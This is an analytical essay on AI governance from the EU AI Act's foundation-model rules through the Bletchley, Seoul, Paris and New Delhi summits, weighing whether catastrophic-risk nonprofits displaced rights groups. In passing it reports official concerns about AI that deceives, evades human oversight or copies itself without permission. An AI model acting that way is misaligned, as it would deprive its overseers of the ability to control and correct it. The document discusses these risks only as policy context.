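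Others reached similar conclusions without FLI. *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"* was published in April 2023. Its lead authors, listed in AI Now Institute's *GPAI is high risk, should not be excluded from EU AI Act*, included Amba Kak and Myers West of AI Now, and Alex Hanna and Timnit Gebru of the Distributed AI Research Institute. Gebru is among the best-known critics of longtermism. The lead authors and more than 50 signatories argued that these models already carried serious risks, that regulators should examine them throughout their life, and that a standard legal disclaimer should not free developers from liability. This is good evidence that catastrophic-risk nonprofits did not impose the issue of model regulation on everyone else.

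### The self-regulation dispute of November 2023

At the trilogue of 24 October 2023, negotiators seemed close to agreeing on a tiered approach, with stricter duties for the most powerful models. Parliament gave up its plan to regulate all foundation models alike, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023). Spain, which held the Council presidency, then drafted tiered rules. Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023) describes a Spanish proposal to give the Commission exclusive power to investigate compliance with certain duties and to require adversarial evaluations of "high-impact" models. In these evaluations, testers deliberately try to make a model fail or cause harm.

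BEUC feared that under the tiers, regulators would adequately cover only the generative AI of very large companies, according to Agence Europe's *BEUC concerned about outcome of potential final round of inter-institutional negotiations*. But Daniel Privitera, who headed KIRA, a German centre on AI risks, argued in an interview with Visser (2023), in *AI Act*, that the EU should limit strict rules to the strongest models. Anyone mainly worried about discrimination has reason to want broad coverage, since a small model can discriminate as well as a large one, while someone who fears new dangerous abilities can reasonably concentrate on the most capable models. FLI did not fit this division neatly, because Brakel and Uuk had asked in July for duties on every general-purpose system.

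On 18 November France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper that rejected any statutory rules for foundation models. They argued that the risks lay in how people applied AI rather than in the technology itself. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reports that they proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through a code of conduct. Developers would publish technical data sheets with each model's intended uses and the results of bias studies, and would face sanctions only after repeated breaches. The code would follow principles that the G7 group of large advanced economies had agreed in its Hiroshima AI Process. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) reports that a parliament official called the paper "a declaration of war".

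The companies supported the three governments. DIGITALEUROPE (2023), a technology industry association, backed limiting foundation-model rules to transparency standards. In Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*, Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory attributed the change of course partly to two European developers, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. Cédric O, a former French minister, ran Mistral's EU relations. Vranken also calculated that industry accounted for 86 percent of high-level Commission officials' meetings on AI that year and 66 percent of Parliament members' meetings on AI. Corporate Europe Observatory campaigned against the companies' position, but its meeting counts are easier to verify than the companies' influence.

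### Joint letters and parallel campaigns

Stanford CRFM (2023), a research centre on foundation models, surveyed positions on the dispute and found that civil-society groups "across the ideological spectrum" wanted requirements for general-purpose models. These groups included FLI, AI Now, the Ada Lovelace Institute and Open Future. They did not always act together, despite this agreement.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) signed the Avaaz letter alongside eleven organisations, including the Civil Liberties Union for Europe, the European Public Service Union, Corporate Europe Observatory and AI Forensics. The letter is undated, but its signatories expected a decision in two weeks, which puts it in late November 2023. They asked negotiators to require fundamental-rights impact assessments from both public and private users of high-risk AI, and not to rely on voluntary codes for general-purpose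 models. FLI thus backed one of the rights groups' central demands when governments were most likely to drop it. EDRi, Access Now and AlgorithmWatch, which had led the rights coalition, did not sign.

Several campaigns overlapped in 2023. The Open Markets Institute, an American think tank, signed a letter supporting Spain's proposal for managing the risks of foundation models (*Major researchers, think tanks, CSOs support Spanish foundation models risk management approach*, 2023). On 28 November, AI experts told the German government that dropping foundation models from the Act would be "a historic failure" (Verfassungsblog, 2023). On 8 December, with the final trilogue still under way, 70 civil-society groups and 34 experts urged legislators to reject attempts to legalise dangerous and discriminatory police AI (Amnesty International, *NGOs and experts warn AI Act negotiators*, 2023). Rights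 groups and catastrophic-risk nonprofits campaigned jointly on general-purpose models in 2022 and again, with different partners, in 2023, but rights groups ran the campaign on policing largely through their own coalition.

The Commission had meanwhile offered a compromise under which the makers of particularly powerful models would document them and accept official monitoring. Fortune (2023) dismissed the compromise as "weak sauce" compared with Parliament's demands. The deal negotiators reached in December was stronger than the Commission's offer.

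### The adopted articles

The Act has two levels of duties for general-purpose models. Under Article 53, all providers must keep technical documentation, inform the firms that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless their model carries systemic risk.

Under Article 51, a model belongs to the higher level if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. This standard rises as the best models improve. The Act presumes that a model meets it if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. A provider above the threshold must notify the Commission but may argue that its model is an exception and presents no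 systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as its number of users, and can amend the threshold itself.

Article 55 also requires providers at this level to evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing, and to assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level. They must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. Until official standards exist, they may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance, so the three governments got a code, though one backed by binding duties.

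How much Article 55 requires depends on the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65), which has three parts:

- The risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models.
- It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
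- It must be able to spread at scale along the chain of firms that build on and use the models.

The second part of the definition explicitly mentions fundamental rights, which rights groups can point to, but the first part is a problem for them. If a leading model ranked women below equally qualified men when employers used it to screen applicants, the company behind it could argue that the risk is not specific to the model's advanced capabilities, because many weaker models would do the same. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025) criticise the definition on this ground. They see no clear reason to call large-scale discrimination or manipulation systemic only when it comes from the most advanced models. A computation threshold can also miss smaller systems deep inside critical infrastructure. Edwards had run the 2022 workshop with FLI,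 so she had supported regulating these models, but she did not want so narrow a concept. The drafters of the Code of Practice later argued over the same wording.

### Recital 110 and the Hiroshima Code

Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs before a law's articles. Courts and officials use them to interpret the articles, but recitals cannot create duties. Recital 110 explains systemic risk with examples, beginning with major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content.

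It then lists risks that "international approaches" have identified. Most of this second list follows the Hiroshima Code, in places word for word. The G7 published the Code, a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, on 30 October 2023. Both texts include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, interference with critical infrastructure, and models that copy themselves or train other models. They also include harmful bias and discrimination, disinformation, and damage to privacy. Both lists end with the risk of a chain reaction that could affect an entire city or field of activity.

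The recital also refers to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a phrase that appears in the declaration governments signed at Bletchley Park on 1 November 2023. This is the closest the passage comes to FLI's founding concern.

The recital contains both groups' concerns, though its second list puts control and weapons before bias and privacy. That order is weak evidence that the catastrophic-risk nonprofits prevailed, because the drafters took most of the list from the Hiroshima process text, which the G7 governments and the EU had already agreed. Catastrophic-risk researchers may have influenced those governments earlier. France, Germany and Italy had cited the Hiroshima process as the basis for self-regulation, but its list of risks now guides how officials interpret a binding obligation.

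### What each side won and lost

| Demand | Who made it | Result in the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory duties for model developers | Both groups, jointly | Accepted, with a code as one way to comply |
| All high-risk requirements for general-purpose providers | Both groups, jointly | Rejected in favour of separate, lighter duties |
| Independent assessment before sale | FLI | Rejected; developers may evaluate their own models |
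| "Know your customer" checks | FLI | Rejected |
| A wider ban on manipulation | FLI | Partly accepted; it covers deceptive as well as subliminal techniques, but not harm to society alone |
| Fundamental-rights impact assessments for all high-risk uses | Rights-focused organisations, with FLI's support in 2023 | Partly accepted; mainly for public bodies, private firms providing public services, credit scoring, and life and health insurance |
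| A ban on remote biometric identification in public | Rights-focused organisations | Partly accepted; only for live use by police, with exceptions for certain searches, threats and serious crimes |
| No self-exemption for developers under Article 6 | Rights-focused organisations | Mostly rejected; developers must document their reasons, and systems that profile people always count as high-risk |

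FLI got the principle it had campaigned for since 2021, but not the independent assessment that would have given the principle most force. Rights-focused organisations also got duties on models, but these suit their concerns less well because systemic risk depends on advanced capabilities. The tiered approach that legislators chose in October 2023 skewed the framing in this way, whereas FLI's July paper had asked for something broader.

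The best argument for displacement is that foundation models took up legislators' time. They dominated the negotiations in the last weeks before the final trilogue, when negotiators also had to settle police use of AI and impact assessments. Rights groups could reasonably feel that their subjects got less scrutiny as a result. But three governments reopened the question of how to regulate the models after a compromise had seemed close, and rights groups also wanted duties on those models. On policing, the groups' opponents were mainly governments that wanted the powers for themselves, and those governments would have had the same votes in the Council without the dispute over models.

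## The Bletchley Park summit of 2023 and the open letter against it

Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, hosted the first international summit on AI safety on 1 and 2 November 2023, while EU legislators were arguing over foundation models. Ministers, company heads, academics and some nonprofits met at Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. Two days before it opened, more than 100 organisations and experts published an open letter to Sunak calling the summit "a missed opportunity".

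### The organisers' plan

*AI Safety Summit* (2023), a set of UK government guidance pages, set out plans to discuss "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced of the day, along with a few narrower systems that might be dangerous. The planned focus was on misuse, such as help with a biological or cyber attack, and on loss of control over advanced systems.

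The organisers accepted that AI could also spread misinformation, discriminate and automate many jobs. They wrote that other international and national processes were better suited to these problems, and mentioned the work of the OECD, the Council of Europe and the G7. The Council of Europe was a poor alternative for rights organisations because they could not join the group drafting its treaty.

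Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, argued on a podcast that nobody in the global discussions had done in-depth work "solely on the Frontier". AlgorithmWatch replied that many well-resourced organisations, often with ties to technology companies, already worked on frontier and catastrophic risks. Both could be right, since Donelan was apparently describing talks between governments, while AlgorithmWatch was describing the work of nonprofits and researchers.

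The organisers planned for about 100 participants, although the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) later put attendance at about 150. According to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023), Matt Clifford, a technology investor and one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, wrote on X that the small venue and the wish for a focused discussion meant "very tough decisions about invitations". He said the only companies attending would be those "building the most powerful models", so that others could scrutinise them, and denied that he was trying to "pull up the drawbridge".

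People without an invitation to the summit could contribute at events beforehand. The UK government counted 24 such events and reported that participants raised deepfakes, job losses and bias. But according to City AM's *Why the next part of the Government’s AI safety plan should be*, the only parts open to the general public were question-and-answer sessions on X and LinkedIn.

The law firm Burges Salmon named seven organisations that took part in roundtables with Donelan: the Alan Turing Institute, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the trade body techUK, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Apollo Research, and Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The last four work mainly on advanced AI or other extreme risks, while only the Ada Lovelace Institute clearly belongs on the rights side. The list may leave out other meetings, but it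 is the best evidence from this summit that catastrophic-risk groups had easier access to ministers than rights groups did.

### The open letter of 30 October

Three British organisations coordinated the letter: Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI; the Open Rights Group, which works on digital rights; and the Trades Union Congress (TUC), a federation of 48 unions. According to Cantwell-Corn's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, the signatories included Amnesty International, Liberty, ARTICLE 19, Privacy International, Access Now and the main American, European and international union federations. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’* also lists British unions of journalists and teachers, and two people who have advised the government: Tabitha Goldstaub, a former chair of its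 AI Council, and Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning.

In the text published by the TUC, the signatories wrote that the summit had marginalised the communities and workers most affected by AI, and that its organisers had involved civil society in a "selective and limited" way. They called the agenda "overly focused on speculation" about remote existential risks. The harms they cited were workers being fired by algorithms, lenders judging borrowers by postcode, biometric surveillance, predictive policing, and artists and small businesses losing out to a few large technology firms.

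The signatories blamed the companies building frontier AI and the government. They pointed out that frontier systems came from "the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". They did not mention effective altruism or accuse any catastrophic-risk nonprofit of taking a place at the summit. The letter's coordinators criticised the same targets in the press. Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group said the government had let businesses that profit from AI set the agenda, and Kate Bell of the TUC objected to leaving AI's future to "tech bros and politicians". The signatories wrote that tackling present harms would "lay the foundations for managing future risks", and did not ask Sunak to ignore future dangers.

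The signatories wrote without seeing an official guest list. Two weeks before the summit, the department in charge refused to confirm who was coming and called this "entirely normal", according to Byline Times' *Transparency Seems to Die a Death at the Government's AI Summit*. The list the government eventually released is dated 31 October, the day after the letter. In RUSI's *Countdown to the AI Safety Summit*, Stephanie Hare also criticised the absence of unions, civil liberties groups and children's rights organisations, and noted that the US Senate had included such voices in its first AI forum.

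Small technology firms also felt excluded. In The Next Web's *Bedazzled by big tech, the UK’s AI summit is overlooking big issues* (2023), start-up founders and an investor complained that large companies dominated the event and that the agenda focused too much on distant threats. They had commercial reasons to want a place, and their complaint shows that the shortage of seats affected more than nonprofits.

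Sunak had defended his priorities in a speech on 26 October. Computer Weekly reported him as saying that people should not be losing sleep over existential risk "right now", but that the consequences would be extremely serious if it materialised. He also said the UK would not rush to regulate, because it could not write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand. He had therefore taken up the main subject of the catastrophic-risk nonprofits without accepting the binding rules that FLI was then seeking in Brussels.

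### The Citizens' accusation against effective altruists

On the day of the open letter, a different group of critics held a rival "People's Summit for AI Safety" in London. The Citizens, a nonprofit that works on democracy, data rights and disinformation, announced the event in *AI Experts, Civil Society, Advocates and Tech Leaders Call Out AI Safety* (2023), which also criticised the leading role of large technology platforms at Bletchley.

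The Citizens went further than the open letter in its criticism. In a separate report, it examined the Frontier AI Taskforce, the government unit it described as driving the summit's agenda. The Citizens attributed the focus on distant risks to "a combined influence of Big Tech and Effective Altruism philosophy". It argued that large companies gain when attention moves away from their present failings, and that effective altruists supply the ideas. It also linked to a Politico article on effective altruism in Sunak's AI policy.

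The evidence consists mostly of career histories, investments and research grants, including large grants from Open Philanthropy and similar funders to one of the Taskforce's experts. These connections show that some of the government's advisers belonged to a small circle that took catastrophic risk seriously. The Citizens produced no document or witness showing that those advisers chose the summit's subject or guests, and it presented much of its case as questions. Its complaint about Clifford was that the co-founders of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had invested in his company, a connection unrelated to effective altruism.

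Sunak also had a large part in the decision. Two weeks before the summit, Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* that he was pressing other governments to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm". Advisers may have persuaded him, so this does not rule out influence by effective altruists. But if he wanted a summit on catastrophic risk, he had the power as prime minister to hold one whether or not any nonprofit asked for it.

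### Counting the guests

The guest list in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) names 120 organisations and governments apart from the host: 46 under "academia and civil society", 40 from industry, 27 governments and seven multilateral bodies. The table below sorts the first two categories. A nonprofit belongs to the group that matches most of its own work on AI, regardless of who funds it or what individual staff believe. Universities have their own row, regardless of individual professors' sympathies.

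| Type of guest | Number | Who they were |
|---|---|---|
| Rights-focused organisations | 5 | Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now Institute, Algorithmic Justice League, Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), Mozilla Foundation |
| Catastrophic-risk nonprofits | 6 | Alignment Research Center, Centre for AI Safety, Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Centre for the Governance of AI, Concordia AI, FLI |
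| Universities and their institutes | 18 | Among them Oxford, Stanford and the National University of Singapore |
| Academies, think tanks and other research or policy bodies | 13 | Among them the Royal Society, the Brookings Institution and RAND |
| Companies and industry bodies | 37 | Among them OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Tencent and techUK |
| Doubtful cases | 7 | See below |

Four of the organisations that are hard to classify lean towards rights work. Real ML and Responsible AI UK signed a statement with rights groups during the summit, but Responsible AI UK is a university-based research programme. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights works on rights, but African states created it. The Omidyar Group, a philanthropic organisation that has supported digital-rights work, appears on the government's list under industry.

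The other three lean towards catastrophic risk. Open Philanthropy funds much of this work but also many other causes. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive people, and Conjecture, a company founded to work on controlling advanced AI, are both listed under industry. There are nine organisations on each side if every doubtful case is included, and five rights-focused organisations and six catastrophic-risk nonprofits if none are.

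These numbers support the complaint that most of the best-known rights organisations were absent, including Amnesty International, Access Now, Privacy International and every trade union, while several leading catastrophic-risk nonprofits attended from a much smaller field. They do not support a claim that catastrophic-risk nonprofits took most of the places available to civil society. An organiser who wanted experts on frontier models would naturally have invited those nonprofits, so much of the difference in seats followed from the choice of subject.

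Companies had far more places than either group. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) counted 34 technology companies among the 40 industry guests, half of which had their headquarters in the United States. The guests also went well beyond those Clifford had described, since Sony, Salesforce and the data-analysis firm Palantir were not known for building the most powerful general-purpose models. If the organisers had replaced all six catastrophic-risk nonprofits with rights groups, technology companies would still have outnumbered rights groups by about three to one.

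In Progress' *Sunak's AI Safety Summit*, Hannah O'Rourke compared the two sides' finances, putting the combined market value of five of the companies at $6.55 trillion and the annual income of the Alan Turing Institute at £51 million. Market value and income are different measures, but the gap is so large that her point still holds.

The list does not show who declined an invitation, who asked for one and did not get it, or how many people each organisation sent. AI Now and Mozilla signed the open letter and were also on the list, so not all of the letter's signatories were outsiders.

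### The first day and the attendees' joint statement

The UK government's programme for the first day had eight roundtables. Four dealt with risks, one of which covered harms to society such as bias, election disruption and inequality. Ministers or government advisers chaired four roundtables, and academics or heads of policy organisations chaired the rest, according to the government's summary of the discussions, *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). None of the chairs came from the eleven clear cases in the table, so neither group of nonprofits held these more influential seats.

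Marietje Schaake of Stanford University chaired the roundtable on society. Its participants concluded that existing frontier AI posed "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". They wanted governments to apply existing privacy and liability law, and to test models in the settings where people use them. Participants in the roundtable on loss of control agreed that current models did not present an existential risk in the usual sense, but that nobody could rule one out for future models. They suggested that restrictions on some frontier development, or even a pause, might be suitable.

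Some of the nonprofits and academics attending the summit issued their own statement on 1 November, which appears in the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023). They asked governments to enforce the laws that already applied to AI and to pass new ones where necessary. They wanted independent testing at every stage of development and deployment, legal liability, ways for people to obtain redress, and regulators with power to punish breaches, and they rejected voluntary measures as a substitute.

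Seven organisations and five individuals signed. Four of the five rights-focused guests signed. The fifth, Mozilla, did not, but Deborah Raji signed with affiliations to Mozilla and the University of California, Berkeley. Real ML, Responsible AI UK and Schaake also signed. The only catastrophic-risk nonprofit to sign was the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. The other five may have declined or never been asked.

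A single signature, from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, makes for a thin coalition, but the statement's wording explains how it was possible. The signatories called for regulation of "the full range of risks that AI systems can raise" and argued that a society without institutions for today's problems would be unprepared for tomorrow's. Someone who mainly fears an engineered pandemic could agree with that. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Post-summit civil society communique* (2023) introduced the statement more sharply, as a call to put established harms first "instead of narrowly focusing on ‘frontier’ models", but those words are not in the statement itself.

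Alexandra Reeve Givens, the head of CDT, told Scientific American in *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?* that she had signed the letter because she worried that a narrow focus on long-term harms "might distract" policymakers and companies from effects on people's rights today. This was a cautious version of the displacement claim, since she warned of what could happen but did not show that a particular protection had suffered.

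### The Bletchley Declaration

On the same day, 28 countries and the EU agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. In the opening paragraph, the governments welcomed international efforts to protect human rights. In the next, they listed areas where people already encounter AI, including housing, employment, education and justice.

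The third paragraph of the Bletchley Declaration is the strongest for rights-focused organisations. In it, the governments recognised a need to address human rights, transparency, fairness, accountability, bias mitigation, privacy and data protection. They called all of these "critically important" and affirmed "the necessity and urgency of addressing them". They turned to frontier models only after this, and saw in them a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Sunak had wanted the word "catastrophic" and got it, but the text does not mention extinction or existential risk.

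Rights fared better in the declaration's order and coverage of risks than in its plans for further work. The governments said that understanding the dangers of the most capable models was "especially urgent", and their joint agenda concerns only "frontier AI risk". Under it, they would build shared scientific evidence, develop policies and safety tests in each country, and support an international research network. They welcomed work elsewhere on bias and privacy and promised general cooperation on a broad range of risks, but set no comparable programme for bias or privacy.

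The Declaration thus reflects the organisers' original plan to leave ordinary harms to other institutions. It is better evidence for the crowding-out charge about framing than the guest list is for the charge about seats. It created no binding obligations for either set of risks, and in it the governments wrote that countries should consider a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation. The signatories of the attendees' statement had instead asked for enforceable rules first.

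The official summary of the talks gives present harms more room than the Declaration does. According to the UK government, participants wanted governments to tackle present harms as urgently as frontier risks, and several said that work on one did not exclude work on the other. The British government also promised that its new AI Safety Institute would examine social harms such as bias and misinformation as well as loss of control. After the summit, four British national academies similarly asked for action on both immediate effects and existential risk in the Royal Academy of Engineering's *UK National Academies joint statement on the UK’s AI Safety Summit*.

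### Companies and the second day

Sunak convened a smaller group for the second day, the summit's most exclusive session. It included the AI Now Institute, a rights-focused organisation, although Byline Times had expected civil society to be excluded altogether. Amba Kak, the institute's executive director, warned the government leaders and company executives in the room that a handful of firms were entrenching their dominance through their hold on data, computing power, talent and capital (*Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*, 2023).

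Under the main agreement reached at Bletchley Park, states would test new models before release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) names the parties as the leaders of ten countries and the EU, and ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. No rights group or catastrophic-risk nonprofit was a party. Testing for dangerous abilities was close to what the catastrophic-risk nonprofits wanted, so they could count it as progress, but the companies only had to promise their support.

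Kak concluded that there had been "a complete industry capture of this conversation", as quoted in AI Now Institute's *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited but Meaningful Progress*. She feared that if companies were allowed to set the tone, they would get regulation that strengthened their own position. On the safety side, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience made a similar complaint by signing the attendees' statement. It joined rights groups in insisting that companies must not "assign and mark their own homework", and in warning that treating a narrow part of the industry as the main experts on AI risk would concentrate power further and lead to unsuitable rules.

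Kak's phrase describes the companies' access fairly accurately. They filled about a third of the guest list and were the only non-governmental parties to the testing agreement, while the two groups of nonprofits together held between 11 and 18 of the 120 places. The phrase is too strong if it means that companies dictated the outcome, because they accepted government testing that many of them had not previously undergone.

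## The summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

Governments met at three more AI summits after Bletchley Park, and by the third the hosts had almost entirely dropped catastrophic risk from the agenda. The series therefore offers a rough test of the charge that attention to catastrophic risk crowded out rights groups. If it had kept them out at Bletchley, they should have gained places or stronger wording as that attention faded.

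### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and the United Kingdom chaired the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. The leaders met by video under the title "towards an Innovative and Inclusive Future", according to the programme in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). In *Opening Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), Yoon told them he wanted to widen the discussion beyond safety to include innovation and inclusivity. The next day, ministers held one session on AI safety and another on sustainability and resilience, whose topics included jobs, disinformation and bias.

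CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* reports that the organisers followed Bletchley's invitation list, but far fewer outsiders took part. The UK government's list of participants has nine academic and civil-society bodies, down from 46 at Bletchley, and twice as many companies and industry bodies (18, down from 40). Under the classification used for the Bletchley guests, two of the nine were rights-focused (the Ada Lovelace Institute and Humane Intelligence, which organises public tests of AI systems) and two were catastrophic-risk nonprofits (FLI and Concordia AI). Rights-focused and catastrophic-risk nonprofits had each lost more than half their places since Bletchley.

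Six Korean organisations, including the digital-rights network Jinbonet and the large civic group People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, protested the day before the Seoul summit opened. Minbyun, an association of progressive lawyers, published their statement with an English version in *인공지능의 위험성으로부터 시민의 안전과 인권을 보호하기 위한 견고한 국제규범* (2024). The organisations complained that critics of the government's AI policy "were not even invited" and that the organisers had not properly disclosed who would attend. They wanted talks open to all countries instead of "an elite club of a few developed countries". Inquirer's *South Korea and Britain host AI summit with safety top of agenda* quoted that phrase for an international audience.

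These groups blamed their own government. They welcomed growing international awareness of AI's dangers, did not complain about existential risk, and asked states for binding rules that companies could not evade.

British groups welcomed the Seoul summit's wider agenda but were dissatisfied with their access to the event. *Reflections on the Seoul AI Summit*, from the Institute for the Future of Work, reported that many panellists at a London discussion welcomed the removal of "safety" from the summit's title because it made room for known harms. It also reported "minimal representation" of civil society and noted that companies had sent lawyers rather than chief executives. In Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit review*, Matt Davies of the Ada Lovelace Institute said the organisers had not necessarily remedied the shortage of unions and civil society at Bletchley. Adam Cantwell-Corn of Connected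 by Data, which had helped coordinate the open letter of 2023, thought the summit's main achievement was to consider a broader range of harms.

Ima Bello, who represented FLI at the summits, largely agreed with Cantwell-Corn that governments should support experts who do not depend on technology companies for funding. She wanted the summits to discuss every risk, present or speculative. She also saw an element of regulatory capture in the companies' voluntary pledges and pointed out that nobody lets pharmaceutical laboratories write their own rules. Davies made almost the same comparison with medicines when he called for regulators with the power to keep AI systems off the market.

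Researchers worried about advanced AI were also dissatisfied. According to the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, twenty-five leading AI scientists warned before the summit that governments had made too little progress since Bletchley. Jan Brauner, a co-author, said developers were treating "safety and ethics as an afterthought".

The Seoul summit produced three government texts. Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a declaration and a statement on scientific cooperation, and ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to a longer statement. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), from Australia's Department of Industry, reproduces all three.

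The ministers were unusually specific about severe risks, describing AI that could help non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, and AI that could evade human oversight through deception or by copying itself without permission. They planned to identify thresholds beyond which such risks would be severe without safeguards. The UK government, one of the hosts, announced in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* that countries would develop proposals in time for the next summit, in France. Separately, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a system if they could not sufficiently mitigate its risks.

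The governments were vaguer about rights. They mentioned human rights as a goal of cooperation and as something AI could help to protect. Ministers listed privacy and accountability among their safety principles, but none of the three texts, all of them non-binding, contains the words "bias" or "discrimination", even though bias was on the programme. Seoul therefore gives some support to the charge that severe risks crowded out rights in the framing of the texts, because severe risks got a plan of work and discrimination did not. It gives no support to the charge that rights groups were crowded out of seats.

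### Paris, February 2025

France promised a more open process for the Paris summit. IFOW reported that Henri Verdier, the French ambassador for digital affairs, wanted to involve NGOs and coalitions of smaller nations, but he did not explain how they could join the working groups. The preparations also included a public consultation by The Future Society.

The AI Action Summit met on 10 and 11 February 2025, with France and India as co-chairs. The five work streams listed in Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review* covered public services, jobs, culture and innovation, trust, and international governance, but none was devoted to severe risks.

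*What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) puts attendance at the Paris summit at more than 1,000. *Paris AI Summit summary*, a set of notes by the academic Knott, lists Max Tegmark of FLI, Gaia Marcus of the Ada Lovelace Institute, Nabiha Syed of the Mozilla Foundation and Nighat Dad of the Digital Rights Foundation, which was founded in Pakistan. It also lists the international and European trade union confederations. The Bletchley guest list had included no unions, so rights-focused organisations gained access in Paris, and Linda Griffin of Mozilla praised the French for "broadening the tent".

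Investors and politicians nevertheless dominated the public part of the Paris summit. President Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French data centres and AI projects. European governments and companies together committed about €200 billion. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, promised to cut red tape. *France's AI Action Summit*, published by CSIS, describes industry and investors looking for business while everyone else seemed to attend "an entirely separate, although very lively, summit". Some side events dealt with loss of control over AI.

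Rights advocates objected to the arguments against regulation and to the projects launched in Paris. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor who works on AI law and ethics, told Computer Weekly that she could not tell which laws were supposed to be holding AI back. Griffin called for scepticism towards claims against regulation. Abeba Birhane, who founded the AI Accountability Lab, questioned the "public interest" projects that governments had launched in Paris. She thought that most of them rested on the belief that technology can solve social problems, and that they would give the public more AI without changing who controls it.

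Catastrophic-risk groups complained more directly. On 6 February the Future of Life Institute (2025) sent Macron recommendations, thanking him for his "clear focus on Action" and appealing to the milestones of earlier summits. Andrea Miotti, head of the campaign group ControlAI, attacked a leaked draft of the declaration, saying in Transformer's *Leaked* that governments had written "absolutely nothing about the global security risks posed by superintelligent AI systems". After the summit, Tegmark called the declaration weak and said it did not address security threats, according to Euronews (2025). The Star's *Researchers reboot push for AI safety after Paris summit bust* (2025) reports that many safety-focused scientists shared this disappointment. Some met in Singapore in late April to agree on research priorities, and Tegmark, who organised the meeting, said its mood was "exactly the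 opposite of Paris".

FLI had expected the Paris summit to give catastrophic risk at least some attention. In a preview, Bello (2025) mentioned that the *International AI Safety Report*, which 30 countries had backed, would be presented there. Governments thus continued to support research on severe risks, but their joint statement did not include the thresholds that ministers had planned in Seoul.

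The final text, which Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) reproduces, covers only civil uses of AI. The participants wanted AI to be safe, secure, trustworthy and based on human rights. They also wanted to avoid market concentration, limit AI's environmental burden and improve its effects on jobs. The open letter against Bletchley had raised the treatment of workers and the dominance of a few large firms, so rights-focused organisations could recognise some of their agenda in the statement. The statement created no duties. Knott counts 58 countries as signatories.

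The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign. A British spokesperson, quoted in a Taipei Times opinion article (2025), said the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance". Tegmark claimed that countries had not signed because the text was weak. That may be partly true of Britain, but it is hard to reconcile with Vance's attack on regulation.

Two decisions soon after the Paris summit hurt rights-focused organisations. The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and ended its work on bias and freedom of expression, although it had promised at Bletchley that the institute would study social harms alongside loss of control. This is the best example in the summit series of rights work possibly being displaced by work on catastrophic risk, because the institute kept its security work, which overlaps with the catastrophic-risk nonprofits'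 concern about misuse. But the government had just declined to sign the Paris statement, and Computer Weekly does not report that any nonprofit asked for the change. The European Commission dropped a proposed directive that would have helped people obtain redress when AI systems infringed their rights, a decision that did not benefit catastrophic-risk nonprofits.

### New Delhi, February 2026

The India AI Impact Summit ran from 16 to 20 February 2026. The government organised it around three "Sutras" (people, planet and progress) and seven "Chakras", or pillars, such as economic growth, human capital, energy efficiency and trustworthy AI. It was the first summit in the series that people could attend without an invitation, and the organisers recorded 600,000 participants.

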